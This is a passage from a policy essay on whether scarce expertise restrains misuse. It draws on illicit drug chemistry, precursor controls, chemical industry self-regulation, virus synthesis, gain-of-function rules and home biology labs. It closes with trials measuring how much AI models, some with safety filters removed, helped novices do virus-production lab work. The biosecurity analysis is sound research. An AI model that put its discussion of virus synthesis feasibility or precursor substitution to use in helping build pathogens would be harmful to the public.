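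This history also gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that new technology gives outsiders less ability than people fear. The phf intruders could do only what the script's author had built in, and exploit kit customers depended on the kit's maker. But limited ability was enough to do a lot of harm. An attacker who can't adapt a tool can still run it against a million computers and wait for the few where it works, while someone trying to grow a pathogen has no comparable option.

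The worm years look most like the burst of harm and later improvement that Kapoor and Narayanan expect. But the worst was over only after about six years of heavy losses, and recovery required pressure from large customers and a company rich enough to take thousands of employees off their normal work. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have no comparable staff to retrain. Recovery was also incomplete. In 2008, the Conficker worm still infected about 370,000 of the computers in Bilge and Dumitras's data before anyone detected it.

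All three readings depend on the fact that, before 2020, hardly any amateurs could find serious new flaws on demand. SATAN, Metasploit and the exploit kits let amateurs use flaws that other people had found. This history therefore contains no case of an embargo surviving when many amateurs could find such flaws themselves.

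## What happened when chemistry spread beyond trained chemists

Amateurs making illicit drugs have copied chemists' published work for decades. Their history shows what happens to chemists' restraint when outsiders can follow the research, and how well governments have done by controlling ingredients instead.

### Research papers as a source of new drugs

In *Legal highs*, a January 2011 essay in *Nature*, the medicinal chemist David Nichols described how strangers had used his work. He had spent nearly four decades making and studying compounds that act on the brain, hoping to find medicines. Between 1992 and 1997 his laboratory published three papers on the effects in rats of MTA, a relative of ecstasy. It looked promising as a treatment for depression. Other people made MTA into tablets without his knowledge. By 2002 six people had died after taking it, though some had also taken other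 drugs or very large doses.

Nichols thinks a knowledgeable person who read the papers carefully might have realised that MTA was dangerous. The makers seem to have cared only that rats responded to it as they did to ecstasy. They were able to make the drug even though they lacked or ignored a pharmacologist's judgement, but this put their customers in more danger.

In October 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* described a European entrepreneur who searched journals with his chief chemist for compounds to sell as "legal highs", new drugs that the law had not yet banned. The entrepreneur called Nichols's work particularly valuable. Nichols told Laura Sanders of *Science News* that the man openly defended the business as legal. KUNC's *Chemist laments illicit drugmakers' use of his discoveries* (2011) reported that illicit makers had searched the literature for decades, but that Nichols was hearing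 from more people outside medicine than ever.

Nichols hadn't broken any professional norm by publishing, since chemists expect one another to publish, and he saw no way to change that. His laboratory once decided not to study or publish on a molecule it knew to be very toxic, but other laboratories were still free to do so. The entrepreneur could get past the skill barrier by employing a chemist. If that chemist had formal training, as seems likely, training doesn't screen out everyone who is willing to sell untested drugs. Amodei's argument is about people willing to commit mass murder, who are presumably much rarer.

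When governments banned the drugs, makers changed the molecules. British sellers marketed one stimulant, mephedrone, as "plant food" while it was still legal. Parliament passed several narrower bans before it prohibited new psychoactive substances altogether in 2016, as Andy Extance recounts in *Chemistry World*. Nichols and Fantegrossi argue that much of the demand for new drugs comes from people who want to sell them before the authorities identify and restrict them. They doubt that potent synthetic cannabinoids would have appeared at all if cannabis had been legal and easy to get.

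Countries had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances by August 2026, according to UNODC (2026), the UN's drugs and crime office. Of these, 110 were new in its 2025/6 reporting period. EUDA (2026), the European Union's drugs agency, monitors 1,050 and learned of 50 new ones in 2025, about one a week. These counts don't measure how many people can make the substances, and they will rise if laboratories look harder. UNODC also reports that a new substance stays in a national market for less than two years on average, so sellers may already be moving on by the time a ban arrives.

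China banned all nitazenes, a family of potent opioids, in July 2025. EUDA thinks this may push the market towards other opioids, including orphines. Laboratories have identified nine new orphines since 2024, and European countries linked 18 deaths to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. These reports began before the ban, so the ban can't be the only cause.

Some responses don't depend on anyone's restraint. Forensic laboratories asked Nichols for samples so they could identify drugs they had never seen. In 2025, nineteen European countries had programmes that let people take home naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience, and it surely saves lives. But at least 7,600 people still died of overdoses in the EU in 2024, mostly after taking several substances.

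### Controlling ingredients instead of people

Restricting sales of a precursor works best when the precursor is hard to make. Methamphetamine makers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. An amateur could learn to make the drug but not these precursors, which take a complex, large-scale industrial process to produce. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

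In mid-1995 the US government acted against the precursor supply and briefly disrupted the market. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared records from before, during and after the shortage. The data came from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
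| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. In a before-and-after comparison, some other change can look like the effect of a policy. Another cause seems unlikely for changes this large and sudden, but the recovery is harder to interpret because many other things could have happened in 18 months.

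Later laws had smaller effects. Congress had regulated the precursors in bulk powder in 1988 and tightened the rules in 1993, 1996 and 2000. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that producers switched each time to sources the law didn't yet cover. Eventually many were using cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted their sale. Most limited how much a customer could buy, had shops keep the packets out of reach and made buyers show identification.

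Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare each state when its law took effect with other places in the same months, to remove changes that affected the whole country. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories closed most often, so total production in the United States fell by less, about 25%. Yet the purity-adjusted price didn't rise, and people at work and in hospital tested positive for the drug about as often as before. Imports from Mexico increased at around the same time. The laws apparently put many small producers out of business, and their customers bought from someone else.

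Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) studied Czech data on methamphetamine-related arrests and non-fatal poisonings. Most of their data series on the drug market changed course around the time the government tightened its rules, but timing alone doesn't show that the rules were responsible. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* notes that the supply of cocaine fell temporarily after American precursor controls in 1989 and 2006, but finds the cause unclear because other efforts didn't have the same effect.

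Makers have changed their ingredients as well as their drugs. According to the European Commission, criminal networks increasingly use "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. The EU added nine chemicals to its controls from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). The Commission also wants to replace its two drug precursor regulations with a single one that is easier to adapt to the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan by 85 votes to four (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026). It would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research, and require online marketplaces to check a seller's authorisation before showing a listing. The ban should cost industry very little because hardly anyone needs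 these chemicals. Ephedrine was much harder to restrict because millions of people with colds wanted it.

### Explosives

A drug business needs precursors constantly, but a bomber may need them only once and can wait, so a brief shortage would hurt the drug business more. However, a bomber has no regular supplier and may have to approach a shop or website as a stranger, which gives someone a chance to notice.

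The EU first restricted the public's access to explosives precursors in 2013. Countries could still let people buy them through licences or registration, and their rules differed widely. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) evaluated that first regulation. The law that replaced it, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), says of the earlier controls that "they have not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" the chemicals. The Commission later listed terrorist attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017 and Lyon in 2019. All came after the first regulation and before the second took effect.

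Since February 2021, governments have had to screen licence applicants, including for a criminal record, according to EUbusiness. The new rules also restrict two more chemicals, and the Commission set up a programme to monitor the rules' effects. It was due to evaluate the rules by 2 February 2026 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2019/1148*, 2019), but it doesn't seem to have published the result. The effects would be hard to measure anyway, because bombings are too rare for a comparison like the one Dobkin and colleagues made between American states, and someone who gives up after a shop refuses to sell usually leaves no record. The list of attacks shows that the first rules sometimes failed, but nobody knows how many bombs they prevented.

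### Self-regulation among people who had the skill

The chemical industry offers a better test of whether a code restrains people who agree to it than illicit drug makers, who never agreed to one. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme worked.

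Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code asked for continuing reductions in waste but didn't say how large they should be. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

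King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant's score in a given year is

RE = E − E*

where E is what it emitted and E* is the estimate. Suppose a plant emits 130 units when the estimate is 100, and 110 the next year when the estimate is 90. Its score falls from 30 to 20, so it has improved by 10 relative to similar plants, even though its emissions fell by 20.

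Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the simplest comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. Neither comparison shows a benefit. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so someone reading only the members' own progress reports could easily have credited the programme.

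In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that this method doesn't properly account for companies choosing to join. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, if Dow were under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it might join the programme, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana. They could then study the Louisiana plant without worrying that its own pollution had influenced the decision. This assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is debatable, though they ran statistical checks on it.

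Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Participants' pollution relative to their workforce fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for other companies, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared similar plants. In some versions of the analysis, joining the programme raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual reductions.

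King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety body is widely thought to have reduced the risk of accidents. That body could report a bad plant to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. By 2002 the chemical industry had moved in this direction, replacing the old codes and introducing a security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The disappointing results therefore apply to the programme before those changes.

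The companies in Responsible Care had plenty of scarce expertise and were few enough to know one another. Their trade association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could put pressure on the laggards. The norm still didn't work, so scarce skill and a small community are not enough. King and Lenox think part of the trouble was that members were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve through publicity as well as through cleaner plants. Ellickson's whalers, by contrast, had to settle who owned a whale, and publicity could not do that.

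Pollution saves a company money every day, while a chemist has nothing to gain from helping someone make a poison. The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which like Responsible Care carry no common penalty, call for conduct that most chemists would follow anyway. Responsible Care is therefore a better guide to what happens with duties that go against people's interests, such as reporting a colleague or turning away a profitable customer.

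### From drugs to chemical weapons

The methamphetamine market's quick recovery from the 1995 shortage probably makes precursor controls look weaker than they would be against a chemical weapons plot. Once the price had tripled, a trafficker with a new source of ingredients could make a great deal of money. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024 (UN News, 2026), but hardly anyone wants to buy a chemical weapon. A would-be poisoner therefore can't count on suppliers competing to help.

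Limits on cold medicines did little for public health because drug users could switch to imported drugs. A similar rule that stopped a third of the amateurs trying to make a poison could still improve security a lot, because no importer would carry out their attacks for them. The benefit could be especially large if AI mainly adds small producers working alone, since these laws affected such producers most.

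Drug makers also have more chances to learn, because many producers try many compounds, their customers report back, and the compounds that sell spread from country to country. A secret group can learn only from its own few attempts. The people who searched Nichols's papers weren't short of ideas for new molecules, so an AI that proposes toxic ones doesn't necessarily remove the main obstacle. A seller of legal highs could stay within the law by altering a molecule, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making any toxic chemical as a weapon, whatever its structure.

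Drugs make the problem look easier than it is in one respect, because an attacker needs far less material than a drug business supplying thousands of customers. Aum Shinrikyo obtained what it needed to make sarin.

Many people have also learned practical chemistry by making illegal drugs, without being bound by any profession's norms, yet mass poisonings have remained very rare. This fits the view that few people want to carry out such attacks. It doesn't prove that thousands of people could have done so and chose not to, because making and spreading a nerve agent takes different skills from making a recreational drug.

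## What happened when DNA synthesis and home laboratories spread

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from companies by post, so someone with the right skills may no longer need a sample of a virus to make it. Over the past 25 years, community and home laboratories have also given people outside universities and companies somewhere to work. If the skill barrier had been the main thing that kept biology safe, biology should have become more dangerous over that period, and outsiders should have caused much of the harm.

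### From poliovirus to horsepox

The poliovirus that Vogel studied usually counts as the first virus that scientists made from a published sequence, without a natural sample. Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook took about three years to make it, although its genome is only about 7,500 letters long. In 2003 a group led by Craig Venter took two weeks to make a shorter virus that infects only bacteria.

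In 2005 US government scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Jeffery Taubenberger's team had spent nearly ten years sequencing its genome from preserved tissue, some of it from a victim buried in frozen ground in Alaska. Terrence Tumpey then made the virus in a high-containment laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on dual-use research, supported publication. Few people could have repeated the work then, but the genome has stayed public and the skill to use it has spread.

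Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, has a genome nearly 30 times as long as poliovirus. In 2016 Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee on smallpox research that they had made the virus in six months for $100,000, according to Berger (2024). They had bought the DNA in fragments by mail from a company, according to Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*. The committee wrote in its report that such work did not take exceptional knowledge or skill, or much money or time. Horsepox doesn't harm people, but the committee was thinking of smallpox, which the world eradicated by 1980 and which only two laboratories are allowed to keep.

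The horsepox project went about 170 times faster per letter of genome than the poliovirus project. Much of the difference came from suppliers, who by then sold longer and more accurate pieces of DNA, leaving the laboratory less to do. Dennis described the same thing happening with the machines that copy DNA.

"Exceptional" is a relative word, though. David Evans, who led the horsepox project, had studied this family of viruses for decades, and the $100,000 didn't cover the laboratory or that experience. His team maintained that the work needed infrastructure few people have. So the committee's remark shows that a good poxvirus laboratory could do this cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do.

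The team defended the project as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case weak and the business case weaker. Critics also objected that the paper explained how the team had overcome problems that anyone trying to make smallpox would face. Two journals rejected the paper before a third reviewed its dual-use risks and published it in January 2018. Bostrom and colleagues model a similar situation, in which several parties judge the same risk and the most optimistic one decides.

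The same technique is useful in an emergency. In 2021 the WHO committee noted that scientists in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its sequence before that country had reported its first case, which helped speed up the response. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have now used AI to produce viruses that didn't exist before.

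Trained scientists in well-equipped laboratories achieved all of this, and no amateur is publicly known to have made a dangerous virus. This is roughly what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because amateurs had no expert to ask for most of this period.

### The influenza researchers' pause

Virologists' best-known act of restraint since Asilomar concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread between people. By 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US advisory board asked the journals considering the two groups' papers to leave out the details of the work.

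On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, with no known violation. The signatories ran many of the world's leading influenza laboratories, so a single letter could cover most of the people able to do the work. They also decided for themselves when to end the pause, and in January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had settled their safety rules.

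The attempt to withhold the details went worse. The board had wanted to share the full papers only with health officials and scientists who had a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's paper, and both papers appeared in full.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics kept arguing that an accident with an altered virus could start a pandemic. In 2014, a mistake at the CDC may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

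| Date | US action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First policy on dual-use research | Agencies review the work they fund on 15 agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Second policy | Universities and other institutions must review it too |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS or MERS |
| 2017 | Review framework | Pause ends; extra review for work that could make a pandemic pathogen more dangerous |
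| 2024 | Combined policy | Merges the earlier rules, from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspends funding for dangerous gain-of-function work |
| July 2026 | New policy | Bans that funding |

The 2024 policy, which NIH described as merging and replacing the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017, was never properly tested. President Trump signed the order to replace it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to write a successor, but they took more than 14 months.

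Research stayed on hold in the meantime. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH told scientists that it would end or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, without exceptions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Where the US rules stand in late 2026

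Earlier US rules mostly applied to listed pathogens. The July 2026 policy covers any agent that could do serious harm and requires scientists to judge the risk themselves. The US government will not fund work with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven barred outcomes. It may fund "potential" gain-of-function work, in which experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", once a new national review board is satisfied that the project won't cross the threshold for barred work. The judgment is hard because scientists must distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial one before applying for a grant. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants said the rules didn't apply.

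Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The chief strategy officer of the microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the society would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training.

The policy hasn't fully taken effect. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes for researchers and had entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy among future changes. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says work already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH has its own rules. Institutions have until mid-January 2027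 to set up their review committees.

The government took decisions away from virologists because of laboratory accidents, a public quarrel among experts and, after 2020, suspicion that research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Amateurs had almost nothing to do with it. The profession lost much of its authority to police itself while the skill was still scarce, which suggests that scarcity alone does not sustain a norm. Outsiders also have to believe that the members are restraining one another.

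### Restraint before anyone has the skill

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

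Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger and called for nobody to create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. One of them, the synthetic biologist John Glass, has said "pretty much everyone agrees" that making them is a very bad idea.

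Turning that agreement into a rule has been slower. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than one might think. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make good medicines, so scientists have to decide at what point between molecule and organism research should stop. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of those who raised the alarm want to ban the work or restrict it heavily, while others think it is too early for a ban.

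A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as barred research under federal grants. According to Huxiu, no government has passed a law against creating them. A private company or a foreign laboratory could therefore still try to do so.

The norm against creating mirror life has the most favourable conditions a norm could have. Hardly anyone is close to being able to break it, those few people know one another, and they give up little by complying because the useful part of the research can continue. The H5N1 researchers, by contrast, had already finished experiments and had papers awaiting publication. Restraint is probably easier before researchers have anything to give up, which is a good reason to agree on rules early. But the mirror life agreement hasn't yet had to restrain a scientist who could succeed, and if AI shortens Glickstein's estimate of 10 to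 30 years, it may have to do so before governments have written laws to support it.

### Amateur biologists

Amateur biologists had a code of conduct before most of them had much equipment. An informal network called DIYbio began in Boston in 2008. In 2011 amateurs met in London and San Francisco, and the Europeans and the North Americans each wrote a short code. Both codes call for working safely, being open about the work and using biology only for peaceful purposes, but neither includes a penalty for ignoring it.

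Community laboratories provide some of the enforcement. Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and similar laboratories charge members to use shared benches and generally allow only harmless organisms. Other people there can notice if someone behaves oddly, and that person can lose access. A 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that only 8% of amateur biologists worked exclusively at home. The true share may be higher, because people hiding something would be unlikely to respond. Still, the finding suggests that new entrants to a field can acquire norms quickly if they need a shared place to work. Chatbots remove one reason to go to such a place by answering questions that people there would otherwise answer, but they can't provide equipment such as a centrifuge.

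Amateurs who have openly broken the norm have mainly endangered themselves. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. Zayner, though famous as an amateur, was a trained scientist with a doctorate in biophysics who had left the profession's institutions.

The most alarming home laboratory had no connection with the hobbyists. Early in 2026 police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas and found what appeared to be an unlicensed laboratory, with refrigerators and containers of unidentified liquids. Investigators linked the house to a man already in custody over another unlicensed laboratory, in a warehouse in Reedley, California. A city inspector had discovered the Reedley laboratory in late 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming out of the supposedly empty building. Inside were containers labelled with the names of pathogens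 and about a thousand laboratory mice.

Federal prosecutors charged the man over the sale of medical tests, not over the pathogens. He has since been convicted, and his sentencing was delayed again in October 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). His business seems to have been selling test kits, and nobody has shown that he planned an attack. But he was outside every system for policing biologists. He had no federal grant to lose and no biosafety committee to satisfy, and the authorities found the warehouse by luck.

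Looking harder for home laboratories can also do harm. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge threw out the case four years later. *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) reported that in July 2026 agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in Irvine, California, who was doing independent cancer research. It was the second such visit that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If AI encourages more people to do science at home, most of those the authorities investigate will probably be harmless, and they may respond to raids by keeping quiet about their work, contrary to the 2011 codes.

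### Trained people who broke the rules

The worst biological attack in recent American history probably came from inside the profession. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory and had helped the investigators. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax had come from, so the attribution also depends on ordinary detective work that no court has tested.

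If the FBI was right, the attack gives a very rough idea of how often experts defect. If 10,000 people have had comparable skill and access in each of the past 25 years, one attack suggests a yearly rate of 1 in 250,000 per person. If 50,000 newcomers gained the same ability and were as likely to misuse it as the professionals, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 18%. But a single attack is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 10 million, which puts the yearly chance for the newcomers anywhere between 0.5% and 67%. These are the chances of another attack like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, not of a pandemic.

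He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford, had a different motive. He believed that he was helping patients, and he expected acclaim. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists at an international summit three years earlier had called it irresponsible to do this before the safety questions were settled, so he is another of Bostrom and colleagues' well-meaning defectors. A Chinese court found that his team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

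Several American scientists had known about the plan, as Ellickson's account of close-knit groups would suggest for such a small community. Some advised He against it, but none alerted the public or the authorities in time to stop him. They had no obvious place to report a colleague in another country, and some assumed that his own institution had approved the work. Other scientists condemned him afterwards, and then the state punished him.

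A case that emerged in July 2026 also concerns what a scientist's colleagues and employer knew. A six-year-old girl with a rare genetic condition died in 2025 after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment from a team led by Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist in Shanghai. Her family had reportedly paid more than $800,000 to help fund the trial (Cara, 2026, *Researcher Faces Investigation for Concealing 6-Year-Old Girl's Death in Gene-Editing Trial*). Qiu didn't disclose the death publicly. The university opened a formal investigation only after *Science* and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks scientific misconduct, reported the death more than a year after it happened.

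## How much expert skill AI supplies: trials and tests

An amateur stuck on an experiment in a home laboratory can now ask a chatbot at any hour. Researchers have tried to measure how much that helps, mostly in biology, by giving similar people the same task, some with AI and some without.

The first trials found that AI helped people little, if at all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat, and access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. The models in these trials are long out of date, and neither trial involved laboratory work.

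### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

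The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that can't copy itself. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Active Site lists Kathleen Vogel, who studied the poliovirus experiment, among its advisers.

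| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row, the trial's main measure, counts four people with AI and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times. They are good evidence against a tenfold effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

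Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight because they added it after the main results proved too sparse. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. They had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished growing cells about six days sooner.

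The results from the group without AI may be more worrying. Five of 76 beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet to help them. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an easier virus than influenza. Most would-be attackers would have neither. Still, if one novice in 15 can get that far without AI, the skill barrier was already lower than "years of training" suggests.

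Forecasters had expected AI to make much more difference. Their median guess was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected that many people who gained the skill would still lack the motive or materials, or fail at the rest of the work.

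AI did better in a smaller trial at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done alone.

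In an earlier version of the study, the Los Alamos team watched volunteers who could talk to the AI and show it video. The AI repeatedly gave them instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Written answers from o1 mostly avoided this problem, but some participants found them so long that reading them slowed the work.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people thought Active Site's result confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, while others blamed the models. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined the participants' chats and notebooks to find out why the models hadn't helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse.

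Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them, which took no manual skill. Then they had to join the pieces by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The success rate among them was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

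If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had had the right plan, and had succeeded as often as those who did have it, about 25 would have finished. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the people without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because someone who picks the right plan is likely to be more careful at the bench as well. But it shows how much of what looks like a "hands-on" failure can be a failure of advice.

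Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was right that beginners struggle to recognise an AI's errors, since about half of those who requested materials ended up with a plan that couldn't work. The reason they failed gives her argument less support, because a developer can correct bad advice in the next model but can't correct a novice's poor manual skills that way. Even with perfect advice about DNA, though, people would still have had to produce the virus, and 82% of the AI group failed at that.

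### Questions on a screen

AI appears far more capable on tests that involve no physical work. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Five statements allow 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The best model in the original 2025 study scored 43.8%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's report on the model.

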